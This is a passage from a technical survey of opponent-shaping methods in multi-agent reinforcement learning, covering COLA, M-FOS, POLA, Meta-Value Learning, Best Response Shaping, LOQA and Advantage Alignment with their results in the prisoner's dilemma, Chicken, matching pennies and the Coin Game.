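−α · (ξ − αH_oξ + α²H_o²ξ − …).

The first term alone is naive learning. Two terms give the best step against an opponent that expects the first player to stand still, three terms add another level of anticipation, and the full series gives the equilibrium. Schäfer and Anandkumar describe this as "what I think that they think that I think" and state that the series would recover high-order LOLA. If so, a single matrix inversion would replace the recursion.

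*COLA* proves that this is wrong. The first two terms are −α(I − αH_o)ξ, which is LookAhead, where a player predicts its opponent's step without trying to influence it. Further terms give higher-order LookAhead. At each order the player predicts the opponent's step more carefully but still treats the prediction as fixed, so no shaping term ever appears.

In the tandem game, the CGD update is 2α(1 − x − y)/(1 + 2α), which is zero at x + y = 1, so two CGD agents settle where naive learners do and avoid the damage that shaping causes. But in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, CGD agents defect even at a look-ahead rate of 1, where LOLA agents learn tit-for-tat. Recursive reasoning about the opponent therefore isn't enough to produce cooperation in this game. Schäfer and Anandkumar designed CGD for games of conflict, and their convergence theorems cover only zero-sum games, where it remains stable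 even when the players interact strongly.

### Solving the equations directly

Without a formula for the limit, one could compute order after order until the updates stop changing, but this needs ever higher derivatives and fails if the recursion diverges. The paper's own method, Consistent LOLA or COLA, skips the recursion. It represents f₁ and f₂ by two small neural networks and trains them until they satisfy the consistency equations:

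1. Draw random pairs of parameters θ₁ and θ₂ from the region of interest.
2. Feed each pair to both networks, which output the two players' updates.
3. Measure the gap between the two sides of each consistency equation.
4. Adjust the networks' weights to reduce the gaps, and repeat.

The networks here are learning rules that, once trained, determine how the two agents change their policies at every step of learning. The method needs only second derivatives of the losses, whatever order of LOLA it approximates. It can also find consistent updates at values of α where HOLA has no limit. At α = 1, for example, 1 − (x + y)/2 is a consistent update for both players in the tandem game, but HOLA's recursion does not converge to it.

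The table shows the remaining inconsistency in five games, at a low and a high look-ahead rate. The HOLA column uses the highest order in the paper's consistency tables, which is 6 for the tandem game and 4 for the others.

| Game | Look-ahead rate | LOLA | HOLA | COLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tandem | 0.3 | 2.61 | 0.66 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Tandem | 1 | 128 | 131,072 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Matching pennies | 1 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
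| Matching pennies | 10 | 0.06 | 6.56 | 0.002 |
| Ultimatum | 0.3 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Ultimatum | 1.1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| Chicken | 0.01 | 0.0009 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0005 |
| Chicken | 1 | 2,429 | 46,637 | 0.01 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | 0.03 | 0.002 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.16 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 39.56 | 381.21 | 1.06 |

In every game, higher-order LOLA is more consistent than LOLA at the low rate and less consistent at the high one. The threshold varies a lot from game to game, and a designer has no obvious way to know it in advance. Where HOLA converges, COLA learns very similar updates.

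COLA agents settled in the tandem game at a rate of 0.8, while LOLA, HOLA and SOS agents did not. In matching pennies at a rate of 10, LOLA and SOS mostly failed to converge, while COLA converged faster than at low rates. More consistent updates were also associated with steadier losses during training. A theorem supports the convergence results for the zero-sum game with losses xy and −xy. Unlike LOLA and SOS, the only linear consistent update converges in this game at every rate, and it converges faster at higher rates. At a rate of 2, each step reduces the squared distance from the equilibrium to about 6% of its previous value.

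In the Ultimatum game, one player proposes splitting $10 either 5–5 or 8–2 in its own favor. The other always accepts the fair split but can reject the unfair one, in which case both get nothing. Accepting always earns the responder more in the short run, so a naive responder learns to accept and the proposer learns to make the unfair offer. But if the responder accepts the unfair split less than 5/8 of the time, the proposer does better with the fair one, since 8 × 5/8 = 5. A responder that shapes its opponent therefore has a reason to refuse. At low look-ahead rates, every method ended with the unfair split. At a high rate, only COLA consistently found the fair one, while LOLA, SOS, CGD and fourth-order HOLA did not. Because both splits total $10, COLA increased the responder's share without increasing the total.

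**The repeated prisoner's dilemma.** At a look-ahead rate of 0.03, COLA agents defected, as LOLA and HOLA agents do. At a rate of 1, where HOLA diverges, they learned a noisy version of tit-for-tat and came close to the best possible total payoff. This is only weak evidence that consistency produces cooperation, because *COLA* reports an inconsistency of 1.06 for these agents, far from zero. At the low rate, the COLA networks were about 80 times as inconsistent as plain LOLA. LOLA, which is not designed to be consistent, also learned a less noisy tit-for-tat at the high rate. The game has ten parameters instead of two, which probably makes the equations much harder to fit.

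The results in Chicken are another reason not to read too much into the consistency figures. With a high look-ahead rate, fourth-order HOLA agents swerved, as COLA agents did, even though HOLA's updates were very inconsistent.

### Consistent agents can still be arrogant

The main theoretical reason to want consistency was that it might stop LOLA from leaving good equilibria. In *Stability and Exploitation in Differentiable Games*, Letcher (2018) had suggested that this "arrogant" behaviour stems partly from the false assumption that the other agent is naive, which consistent agents do not make.

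In the tandem game at α = 1, *COLA* gives −2(1 + x + y) as another consistent update. This equals −4 at every stable fixed point, where x + y = 1, so both agents still move away from equilibrium. The paper also proves that, at any look-ahead rate, no linear consistent solution can preserve more than one of the game's infinitely many stable fixed points.

*COLA* takes this to contradict the earlier explanation, but the order-by-order calculation suggests that the false assumption does account for much of the harm, which fits Letcher's word "partly". Going from LOLA to the consistent limit cuts the average loss from 0.41 to 0.20 at α = 0.1, and from 17.81 to 0.60 at α = 0.3. The remaining harm seems to come from shaping itself. Under the consistency equations, as in LOLA, each agent computes its update as if the other could already respond to it, a feature that Letcher and colleagues had criticised.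 Each agent is right about the other's learning rule but still pushes, expecting a concession that comes too late.

The tandem game also shows that consistent updates need not be unique. For every α, there are two linear ones that treat both players alike. The agents stop at different points under the two updates, but the average loss at both points is 2α. At α = 1, the HOLA formula is one of these updates, −2(1 + x + y), plus a term that doubles with every order. In practice, COLA found similar updates across five training runs in matching pennies and the tandem game, with cosine similarities of 0.97 to 1.00. But if two designers arrived at different solutions, their agents would again be wrong about each other.

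Economists had met the same difficulties with conjectural variations equilibrium, an idea older than Nash equilibrium. In it, each firm makes the best choice it can given its belief about how its rival's choice depends on its own. The equilibrium is consistent if these beliefs are true. In *Consistent Conjectural Variations Equilibrium*, Calderone, Chasnov and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when two players with quadratic costs repeatedly update their beliefs to match each other's best response. This process resembles HOLA, with actions in place of learning steps. When each player controls a single number, it generally has two fixed points, one stable and one unstable. For larger games, they derived conditions under which exactly one stable equilibrium exists.

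Even with quadratic costs, a consistent equilibrium may not exist. *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games* (2025) notes that some models of two competing firms may have no consistent beliefs of a simple form, such as a polynomial. It is also an open question whether the COLA equations have a solution in every game. If they don't, then in some games no pair of shapers can be right about each other at any order of LOLA.

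COLA has also remained a method for small games. Lee and colleagues, writing in November 2026, note that it needs the opponent's parameters, payoffs and learning rule, and that its networks must be fitted to each game. Its assumption holds only if both agents use it. A designer who knows less about the opponent needs a shaper that learns from experience how the opponent responds.

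## M-FOS, 2022: a meta-learned shaper exploits LOLA

Lu and colleagues built a meta-learned shaper in 2022 and named it Model-Free Opponent Shaping, or M-FOS. LOLA needs a formula for how its opponent learns, because it differentiates through the opponent's learning step. M-FOS is model-free, meaning it needs no such formula, and it practises against a learning opponent many times and keeps the behaviour that earns it the most reward. Lu and colleagues present it as the first learning algorithm to exploit LOLA. If it does, the arms race continued past order 1, contrary to what the experiment by Foerster and colleagues had suggested.

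### The meta-game

Lu and colleagues turn the opponent's learning into a meta-game, in which each step is a whole episode of the underlying game, such as one infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. The state is the pair of policies the players used in the last episode. M-FOS's action is the policy it will use in the next episode, and its reward is the return it gets in that episode. Between steps, the opponent updates its policy with its own learning rule.

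Write θ₁(t) and θ₂(t) for the policies in episode t. Then

θ₁(t+1) ~ M_ω(θ₁(t), θ₂(t))

θ₂(t+1) = f(θ₁(t), θ₂(t)),

where f is the opponent's learning rule and M_ω is a neural network with weights ω, which outputs a probability distribution over M-FOS's next policy. Naive learning and LOLA fit the same scheme, with a fixed formula in place of the network. Training adjusts ω to maximise the expected sum of V₁(θ₁(t), θ₂(t)) over many episodes:

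1. Draw random opening policies for both players.
2. Calculate both players' returns.
3. Let the opponent update its policy, and let the network choose M-FOS's next one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the opponent has made 100 updates. This is one meta-episode.
5. Adjust ω to raise the total reward, and start again with a fresh opponent.

M-FOS doesn't differentiate f or require access to the opponent's rewards. It only needs observations of what the opponent does after each update. Because its reward covers 100 updates, it can accept an early loss that leads to a larger gain much later, which LOLA can't do.

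Lu and colleagues adjusted ω with either proximal policy optimisation (PPO) or a genetic algorithm. PPO is a standard policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the network, so it searches close to the current one. The genetic algorithm tries 2,048 variants of the network at a time, keeps the best one, and makes large random changes to it to produce the next 2,048, which can be very different from the current network.

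After training, ω stays constant, so M-FOS starts play with a fixed rule for changing its policy. Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023) remark in *Meta-Value Learning* that M-FOS learns to *act* with learning awareness more than it learns to *learn* with it. A LOLA agent improves its policy in small steps, whereas M-FOS can switch from a cooperative policy to a hostile one from one episode to the next.

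### Training a fixed policy or an opening policy

Two related methods also train an agent over many of its opponent's updates, but they give it less freedom than M-FOS has.

*The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) describes how to train one policy that stays the same while the opponent learns. In an inner loop, a naive learner takes 50 learning steps against the policy. An outer loop then changes the policy to raise its total return over those steps, either by differentiating through the whole sequence or by evolution strategies, which try random variations and move towards the ones that did well. This amounts to an automatic search for policies like Press and Dyson's extortioner. In 11 of 12 two-player games, the trained policy did as well as the best alternative tested, and in the prisoner's dilemma it did much better. Balaguer and colleagues also trained a policy to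 divide a common fund among four contributors to raise the contributors' own welfare. It still worked when they replaced the artificial contributors with people, in an experiment with 236 groups.

A policy that never changes gains nothing in a game of pure conflict. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where the opponent will learn the best reply to any fixed policy that departs from equilibrium. M-FOS can change its policy before the opponent has learned that reply.

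*A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2020) trains only the initial policy. Its method, Meta-MAPG, assumes that both players then follow ordinary policy gradients. The gradient for the initial policy has three terms. The first is the usual policy gradient for the first episode, the second accounts for how the initial policy changes the agent's own later learning, and the third for how it changes the opponent's. The third term closely resembles LOLA's shaping term, although Kim and colleagues derive it without a Taylor expansion. It matters even in the two-number game with returns xy and −xy, where an earlier method without this term got worse during training and Meta-MAPG learned to win.

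Meta-MAPG could handle only 7 learning steps in the prisoner's dilemma, so Lu and colleagues wrote M-MAML, a version that uses exact gradients and could handle 100. In that game, M-MAML mostly learned to open with something close to tit-for-tat.

### Results in the prisoner's dilemma

Lu and colleagues ran each experiment ten times, with memory-one policies and exact returns. Each cell below gives both players' average returns, with the row player's first.

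| Own learning rule | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against M-MAML | Against M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.98, −1.98 | −1.52, −1.30 | −1.28, −1.25 | −2.14, −0.51 |
| **LOLA** | −1.30, −1.52 | −1.09, −1.09 | −1.04, −1.15 | −2.09, −0.73 |
| **M-MAML** | −1.25, −1.28 | −1.15, −1.04 | −1.17, −1.17 | −1.86, −0.67 |
| **M-FOS** | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.73, −2.09 | −0.67, −1.86 | −1.01, −1.01 |

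M-FOS is the only rule that earns more than the −1 of mutual cooperation, and it does so against every opponent except itself. The naive learner and LOLA both average less than −2 against it, so they would have done better by defecting in every round.

The returns imply that the naive learner cooperated in about 95% of rounds and M-FOS in about 40%. With LOLA as the opponent, the figures are about 82% for LOLA and 36% for M-FOS.

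M-FOS keeps a naive learner's reward below −2 by changing policy at the right moments. A fixed extortionate policy couldn't do this for long, because the learner would discover that defecting earns a higher reward. M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the learner has become cooperative, then alternates between a policy resembling extortion, which keeps cooperation attractive, and plain defection, which exploits it. The learner responds to each change with one gradient step, which isn't enough to reach its best reply. By the time it has moved some way towards defection, M-FOS is rewarding cooperation again.

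To separate this trick from ordinary extortion, Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against an opponent that sees M-FOS's next policy in advance and takes a thousand gradient steps to find its best reply before the episode begins. M-FOS still averaged −0.71. Its learned policy keeps the two players' payoffs close to a straight line that favours M-FOS, which is characteristic of Press and Dyson's extortion. The extortioner with factor 3 from the first section also gets −0.71 against an opponent that always cooperates, though this may be a coincidence. The difference between −0.71 and −0.51 roughly indicates how much M-FOS gains from the naive learner's slowness.

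Lee and colleagues have since reproduced the result against naive learners. M-FOS averaged about −0.48 and its opponent about −2.17 in two runs. They also tested a version given its own policy and the last 20 rounds of play, but not the opponent's policy. With payoffs where mutual cooperation gives 3, this version earned 3.13 against a naive learner, compared with 3.88 for the version given both policies. Most of the advantage over mutual cooperation therefore depended on access to the opponent's policy.

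### How solid is the exploit of LOLA?

The main table combines the better result of the two training methods for each opponent. Lu and colleagues list them separately in an appendix, with M-FOS's return first:

| Opponent | M-FOS trained with PPO | M-FOS trained with the genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.745, −1.69 |
| LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 |
| M-MAML | −0.84, −1.52 | −0.67, −1.86 |

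M-FOS exploited LOLA only when it was trained with the genetic algorithm. When it was trained with PPO, the two cooperated almost perfectly, and LOLA scored 0.01 higher. Cooijmans and colleagues report nearly the same result, with each scoring −1.02.

This fits the warning by Foerster and colleagues that an adversary might search globally for a way to exploit LOLA. The genetic algorithm is much closer to a global search than PPO is. So LOLA has a weakness, but it seems hard to find by following a gradient.

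Cooijmans and colleagues provide further evidence with their own shaper, MeVa, which considers the long-term effects of its updates, as M-FOS does, but must change its policy gradually. It uses gradient ascent on a learned "meta-value", the discounted sum of the returns it expects over all future learning steps. Against a naive learner, MeVa did about as well as M-FOS, earning −0.55 to the learner's −2.00, but against LOLA it earned −1.15 to LOLA's −1.03. A long horizon alone was therefore not enough to exploit LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma.

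M-FOS also needs to practise against LOLA to exploit it. Lu and colleagues listed generalisation to different opponents as an open question when they presented M-FOS. Lee and colleagues partly answered it with a tournament in which M-FOS, trained only against naive learners, played a LOLA agent that inferred M-FOS's policy from its actions. M-FOS averaged 1.66 and LOLA 1.53, where mutual cooperation scores 3 and mutual defection 1, so neither exploited the other and both did badly.

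LOLA is easier to exploit in matching pennies. There M-FOS won 0.19 per round from LOLA with PPO and 0.10 with the genetic algorithm, and in Lee and colleagues' tournament it won 0.16 without having practised against LOLA. A player at the equilibrium of this game can't lose on average, so LOLA must have been drawn away from it. MeVa won even more, at 0.30. (Cooijmans and colleagues did find a mistake in Lu and colleagues' matching pennies experiments. They treated the two roles in the game as interchangeable, which makes the results for M-MAML meaningless.)

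The contest was uneven even in the prisoner's dilemma. M-FOS saw both policies exactly and trained on a very large number of meta-episodes, about 4.2 million at the settings Lee and colleagues used. LOLA started each meta-episode afresh and applied the same formula throughout. Its designer could not respond, for instance by changing the look-ahead rate. The experiment therefore shows that someone who knows an opponent's learning rule and can practise against it at length may be able to exploit it, but not that M-FOS would beat a LOLA user who could also prepare.

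### Chicken: who commits first

In Chicken, LOLA beat M-FOS by 0.87 to −0.94. LOLA's first update usually commits it to going straight permanently. The best reply is then to swerve every time, which scores −1, so M-FOS did close to the best it could.

M-FOS lost because its opening policy was random, and in this game the opening policy matters more than how far ahead an agent looks. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its opening policy too, it scored 0.5 and LOLA scored −1.5. M-FOS could now influence LOLA's first update, before LOLA had committed to a strategy. M-MAML, which also chooses its opening policy, lost to LOLA by −0.42 to 0.40, a much smaller margin than that of the ordinary M-FOS.

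Cooijmans and colleagues found a similar result for M-FOS with a random opening, which scored −1.16 to LOLA's 0.79. But their two LOLA agents averaged −1.64 against each other, far better than the −85.96 that Lu and colleagues reported. How badly LOLA agents do against each other evidently depends on details of the set-up.

In Lee and colleagues' milder Chicken, where the players' payoffs total at least 5 unless they crash, M-FOS scored 0.38 and LOLA 0.11, so they must have crashed in at least 90% of rounds. The two did well together only in Stag Hunt, where each player gets 4 if both hunt the stag. M-FOS scored 3.77 and LOLA 3.83.

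### Meta-self-play

If two M-FOS agents play each other, each needs to learn how to shape an agent that is learning to shape it. With higher-order LOLA, this leads to an infinite regress, because the formula for each agent's update contains the formula for the other's. M-FOS avoids the regress because neither agent uses a formula for the other's update. Each plays against the other's current network and adjusts its own weights according to its rewards, as it would in any other game.

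Lu and colleagues call this meta-self-play. They point out that it amounts to independent learning in the meta-game, and that independent learning is unstable in games of mixed interests and its outcome depends heavily on where the agents start. Two naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma have the same problem.

"Model-Free Opponent Shaping" solves this by choosing the starting point. Each M-FOS agent first trains only against a naive learner. The probability of facing one then falls from 1 to 0 as another M-FOS agent takes its place, slowly enough for each agent to keep playing nearly as well as it can against the current mixture. The schedule borrows from cognitive hierarchies, a theory of human play, and from a game-theoretic idea for choosing among several equilibria, in which players begin with a shared guess about how a rational player would act and revise it step by step. Here the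 shared guess is the best response to a naive learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, that response is extortionate, yet the two agents finish with something close to tit-for-tat and average −1.01. Later work examined why extortioners that train against each other come to cooperate. In Chicken, the two M-FOS agents average −0.01, so they almost never crash.

Practice against other shapers is essential to this result. Lee and colleagues reproduced the cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, with an average score of 2.988 out of 3. But M-FOS agents trained only against naive learners did about as badly against copies of themselves as any method in the tournament, scoring 0.005 on a scale where the best entrant scored 1. Agents trained through meta-self-play scored 1.028. The cooperating agents were also tested with the same partners they had trained with, so the result doesn't show whether two M-FOS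 agents from different designers would cooperate.

M-FOS does not fully remove the regress. When an M-FOS agent updates its weights during training, it treats the other agent's weights as fixed, just as a naive learner treats the other policy as fixed. It is therefore still a naive learner across meta-episodes, even though it shapes its opponent within each one. A more elaborate agent could in principle shape how M-FOS trains, roughly as LOLA shapes a naive learner.

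### The Coin Game

A network can't easily take one neural network as input and output another, so Lu and colleagues changed M-FOS for the Coin Game. It no longer receives the opponent's parameters. Instead, one network takes the games from the previous episode as input and outputs a short list of numbers. A second network, which plays the game, receives this list as an extra input throughout the next episode. The second network has a memory that lasts for one episode, so it can also react to what the opponent does within the game. PPO trains both networks together. Each meta-episode consists of 16 episodes of 16 steps.

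The opponent learns from 512 games played in parallel, and no single game would show what it had learned from the others. The original M-FOS therefore averages information across the whole batch, as Khan and colleagues noticed, although Lu and colleagues don't discuss this in detail.

Against a naive PPO learner, M-FOS earned 44.26 over a meta-episode and its opponent earned −24.62. Two M-FOS agents playing each other earned 20.56 each, and two naive learners earned 4.25 each. The naive learner also learned to pick up more coins of its own colour when it played M-FOS, which suggests that M-FOS influenced its learning.

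The evidence from the Coin Game is weaker than that from the matrix games. In Lee and colleagues' three runs with the original code, M-FOS exploited the naive learner even more, by 70.89 to −75.00 on average, but meta-self-play reached their target in only one run of three. Khan and colleagues found that a fixed policy without memory, trained as in *The Good Shepherd*, exploited naive learners more than M-FOS did, and they conclude that simple strategies are enough to shape an opponent in this game. Lu and colleagues did not test LOLA in the Coin Game, because earlier work had found that it achieved little even in a simplified version, so their result that M-FOS exploits LOLA covers only small matrix games.

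### M-FOS as a move in the arms race

We can read the prisoner's dilemma results, like those of Foerster and colleagues, as a game in which each player chooses a learning rule. The table shows what happens when a player switches from LOLA to M-FOS.

| Other player's rule | Change in own return | Change in the other's return |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | +0.79 | −0.62 |
| LOLA | +0.36 | −1.00 |
| M-FOS | +1.08 | −0.28 |

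M-FOS is the best choice whatever the other player uses, so both players should adopt it. The arms race then ends, at least among these four rules, and two M-FOS agents get −1.01 each, slightly more than two LOLA agents. But when the first player switches, a LOLA opponent loses a full point per round, as much as the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

With PPO alone, however, there is little incentive for an arms race. The gain from switching from LOLA to M-FOS falls from 0.36 to 0.06 against a LOLA opponent, and from 1.08 to 0.01 against an M-FOS opponent. Two LOLA players would have little reason to change. The larger gains require designers to use a genetic algorithm against LOLA and PPO against other M-FOS agents, which means they must know which opponent they will face.

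"M-FOS" also refers to a different network in each pairing, because Lu and colleagues trained it separately for each opponent. A real designer must choose one network before meeting an unknown opponent, and results from Lee and colleagues suggest that this constraint matters a good deal. A network trained to exploit naive learners defects against others trained the same way, so two designers who both chose M-FOS for that purpose might never reach the cooperative cell.

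In Chicken, by contrast, designers could keep switching methods without settling on one. With random openings, the best reply to M-FOS is LOLA, the best reply to LOLA is M-MAML, and the best reply to M-MAML is M-FOS. An M-FOS agent that learns its opening beats LOLA and might break this cycle, but that depends on how two such agents would fare when each tries to commit before the other.

### The worry, and a reply

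In the Cooperative AI Foundation's article on M-FOS, Christian Schroeder de Witt, one of the method's inventors, explains why this might matter outside toy games. He considers naive learners and LOLA unsafe to deploy because M-FOS can exploit both. People who use learning agents would then have an incentive to adopt M-FOS or to train their agents against it. He expects that someone could also build a "Meta-M-FOS" that exploits M-FOS, and perhaps further levels above that. If protection always requires a more sophisticated learner, computing costs rise at each level, and those who can't afford them get exploited. This is a worry about inequality as much as about conflict, and it would remain even if the best-equipped agents all cooperated.

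Schroeder de Witt suggests several remedies. Agents could learn to detect extortion and then punish the extortioner, refuse to deal with it, or report it to a trusted authority. M-FOS becomes harmless if its designer changes its objective. When it maximised the average reward of both players, it led every opponent tested to full cooperation. He also suggests that wider adoption of M-FOS might help, because M-FOS agents cooperate with each other. This is true of agents trained through meta-self-play, but not of those trained only against naive learners.

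Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) raise a broader security concern in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, arguing that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system, so testing each one in isolation isn't enough. LOLA is a reasonable example. A designer who tested it in the prisoner's dilemma only against naive learners and copies of itself would see it earn at least −1.30, and would have no warning that it earns −2.09 against M-FOS.

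In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) object that M-FOS "changes the game". Their method, like LOLA, searches for a single good policy. M-FOS searches for a rule that picks a new policy before every episode, and its score is the total reward across all episodes. They therefore consider the two kinds of method not comparable.

This is a fair objection to ranking M-FOS above LOLA. LOLA isn't designed to maximise its return over 100 episodes, so losing on that measure doesn't make it worse at finding a good policy. But the objection is a weaker answer to the worry about deployment. An agent that keeps learning while it interacts with others is in the meta-game whether or not its designer intended it, and an opponent can exploit its learning.

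In the prisoner's dilemma, a LOLA agent that has learned tit-for-tat can limit exploitation simply by no longer updating. With a discount factor of 0.96, no opponent can then beat it by more than 0.12 per round, because after the first round it only repeats the opponent's previous move. M-FOS's lead over LOLA was 1.36 per round, so nearly all of it depended on LOLA continuing to learn. Stopping is less attractive in games where no policy as safe as tit-for-tat is known, or where the agent has to adapt to changing conditions. In those games, the designer still has to choose between an agent that others can shape and one that can't learn.

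## Shaping in larger games and with less knowledge of the opponent, 2022 to 2025

A LOLA agent needs its opponent's parameters. M-FOS, in its original form, needs to see both policies exactly and to practise against the opponent millions of times. Few real opponents would allow either. Between 2022 and 2025, researchers developed shapers that need less access to the opponent and can learn in games where the policies are neural networks. If these methods work, people could use shaping outside small matrix games, and an arms race would become a more practical worry.

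Most of the experiments don't test for an arms race. The usual procedure is to train an agent against copies of itself, stop its learning, and play the finished policy against a few fixed opponents, such as one that always defects. This shows whether the policy reciprocates, but not what a designer would gain by switching learning rules, because the opponent is either a copy or doesn't learn.

### POLA: the same policy in other parameters

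LOLA's update depends on how the designer writes a policy down. In an earlier example, player 2 cooperated with probability c in every round, and player 1 cooperated with probability p after cooperation. With a look-ahead rate of 0.1, LOLA's gradient for p is about −0.10, so player 1 becomes less willing to reward cooperation. Suppose the designer instead describes player 2's policy by a number u, with c = 2u. Player 2 behaves exactly as before, but its return changes twice as fast with u as with c, and each unit of u moves c by 2. The imagined learning step therefore moves c four times as far. This makes the shaping term four times as large and changes the gradient for p to about +1.06, so player 1 learns to reciprocate.

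Neural networks make the problem worse, because many sets of weights produce the same policy. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* shows this using two networks with the same design and the same policy but different weights. After one LOLA update, their policies were very different. Zhao and colleagues also rewrote the five-parameter policy by mixing its parameters, and LOLA then never found tit-for-tat.

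Their method, proximal LOLA or POLA, limits how far the *policy* moves rather than its parameters. Player 1 chooses the new parameters θ₁′ that maximise

V₁(θ₁′, θ₂′) − β_out · D(π_θ₁, π_θ₁′),

where θ₂′ is player 2's expected reply, which maximises

V₂(θ₁′, θ₂′) − β_in · D(π_θ₂, π_θ₂′).

D measures how much the action probabilities of two policies differ, and the two β's set the penalty for changing a policy. The result depends only on how the policies behave, not on how they are parameterized. Solving the problem exactly is usually infeasible, so POLA agents approximate the solution with many small gradient steps, which requires many simulated games per update.

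In 2022, POLA agents that remembered the whole game almost always cooperated with each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while LOLA-DiCE agents often learned to defect. POLA agents also cooperated in the Coin Game, even when they had to infer each other's policies from their actions. The main tests used only self-play and an opponent that always defects, so they did not show whether another learner could exploit POLA.

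### Meta-Value Learning: a value for both policies

POLA still looks only a few learning steps ahead. Meta-Value Learning, the 2023 method behind the MeVa agents of the previous section, replaces the fixed look-ahead with the learned meta-value U, which satisfies

U(θ₁, θ₂) = V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + δ · U(θ₁′, θ₂′).

Here θ₁′ and θ₂′ are the parameters after both players' next update, and δ is a discount factor for learning steps.

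This extends the horizon, but the agent must still know both policies because U takes them as input. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024) point out in *LOQA* that such methods become harder to use as the policies grow. Meta-Value Learning did play against another shaper, LOLA, and exploited it in matching pennies but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Best Response Shaping: training against an opponent that adapts fully

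In *Best Response Shaping* (2024), Aghajohari and colleagues tested whether an opponent could exploit POLA. They trained six POLA agents for the Coin Game and set them against a tree search, which approximates the best reply to a fixed policy by simulating many continuations of the game before each move. The search earned more by sometimes defecting than it would have by always cooperating.

Their own method trains an agent against an approximate best responder from the start. The responder, a neural network called the detective, learns to play well against many past versions of the agent. Before each move, the detective receives a short summary of the agent's behaviour, obtained by simulating how a random player would fare after each possible action. The agent can differentiate through the detective's choices to learn which policies make a well-adapted opponent cooperate. The method requires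 a simulator and the opponent's rewards, but not the real opponent's parameters.

The table gives average rewards per step in the Coin Game, where two unconditional cooperators earn 0.34 each.

| Agent | Against itself | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Best Response Shaping | 0.33 | −0.11 |
| POLA | 0.23 | −0.03 |

The tree search always cooperated with the Best Response Shaping agents. POLA agents retaliated more strongly than Best Response Shaping agents against constant defection, but less often when the two methods played each other. In those games, POLA agents took the other agent's coin 950 times just after that agent had cooperated, and Best Response Shaping agents retaliated in 84% of these cases. Best Response Shaping agents did the same to POLA agents 72 times, and POLA agents retaliated in 31% of those cases.

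The six POLA agents also differed from each other. Two exploited the other four, which were more cooperative, but could not cooperate with copies of themselves. A designer who chooses POLA therefore can't be sure which kind of agent will result.

Best Response Shaping needed self-play, as well as anticipation of a best responder, to produce cooperation. It adds a term in which the agent plays itself, with the same parameters on both sides. Aghajohari and colleagues prove that in a symmetric game this is equivalent to training for the *sum* of the two players' returns. Without the term, agents trained with exact returns learned extortion in the prisoner's dilemma. In the Coin Game, agents trained without it exploited both the tree-search opponent and an unconditional cooperator, and failed to cooperate with themselves. This suggests that a shaper trained only for its own return tends towards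 extortion when its training assumes that the opponent will adapt fully.

### LOQA: steering the opponent's action values

LOQA, also from 2024, does without the detective. It assumes that the opponent prefers actions with higher action values. An action value Q²(s, b) is the return that player 2 can expect if it takes action b in situation s and plays as usual afterwards. LOQA assumes that player 2 takes b with probability

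π²(b | s) = exp(Q²(s, b)) / Σ_b′ exp(Q²(s, b′)).

Player 1 can change these values through its future behaviour. If it defects more often after player 2 defects, the value of defecting falls for player 2, who should then defect less. LOQA differentiates player 2's action probabilities directly, so it needs neither second derivatives nor simulated learning steps. It needs the opponent's rewards and an estimate of the opponent's action values. If the opponent chooses its actions in some other way, LOQA may fail to shape it.

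In the Coin Game, LOQA agents averaged about 0.3 in self-play, where the maximum was about 0.35, and −0.05 against an opponent that always defects. They trained in two hours, compared with eight for POLA. On larger grids, an agent needs more steps to retaliate, so random exploration is less likely to discover reciprocity. All three LOQA runs still met the strictest performance threshold on grids up to six by six, while no POLA or M-FOS run met it on any grid larger than three by three. LOQA therefore outperformed POLA in this game, but the thresholds covered only self-play and play against an opponent that always defects.

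### Advantage Alignment

Later in 2024, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced LOQA's shaping term to a product of advantages. Player 1's advantage in round t, A¹_t, is how much better the two players' actions were for player 1 than its average prospects in that situation. The derivation starts from the gradient that LOQA follows:

∇₁V₁ = E[ Σ_t γ^t · A¹_t · (∇₁ log π¹(a_t | s_t) + ∇₁ log π²(b_t | s_t)) ].

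The first term in the brackets is the ordinary policy gradient. The second would normally be zero, but here the opponent's choices depend on its own action values, which depend on player 1's policy.

1. Let β measure how strongly the opponent's choices respond to its action values. If we ignore the denominator in LOQA's formula, log π² is β · Q², so the second term contributes β · A¹_t · ∇₁Q²(s_t, b_t).
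2. Player 1 influences Q² through its later actions. By the standard policy gradient formula, its action in a later round k contributes A²_k · ∇₁ log π¹(a_k | s_k).
3. Each pair of an earlier round and a later one therefore adds a product of player 1's earlier advantage and player 2's later advantage. Collecting these products by the later action gives a modified advantage:

A*_t = A¹_t + βγ · (Σ_{k<t} γ^{t−k} · A¹_k) · A²_t.

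An agent can put A*_t in place of A¹_t in a standard method such as PPO. (Careful bookkeeping of the discounts would actually give all past rounds equal weight. In their implementation, Duque and colleagues used a plain sum of past advantages divided by 1 + t, which worked better.)

The sign of the product determines what the shaping term does:

| Player 1's past advantages | Player 2's current advantage | Player 1's current action becomes | Meaning |
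|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | More likely | Return a favour |
| Positive | Negative | Less likely | Avoid harming a cooperator |
| Negative | Positive | Less likely | Withhold help from a defector |
| Negative | Negative | More likely | Retaliate |

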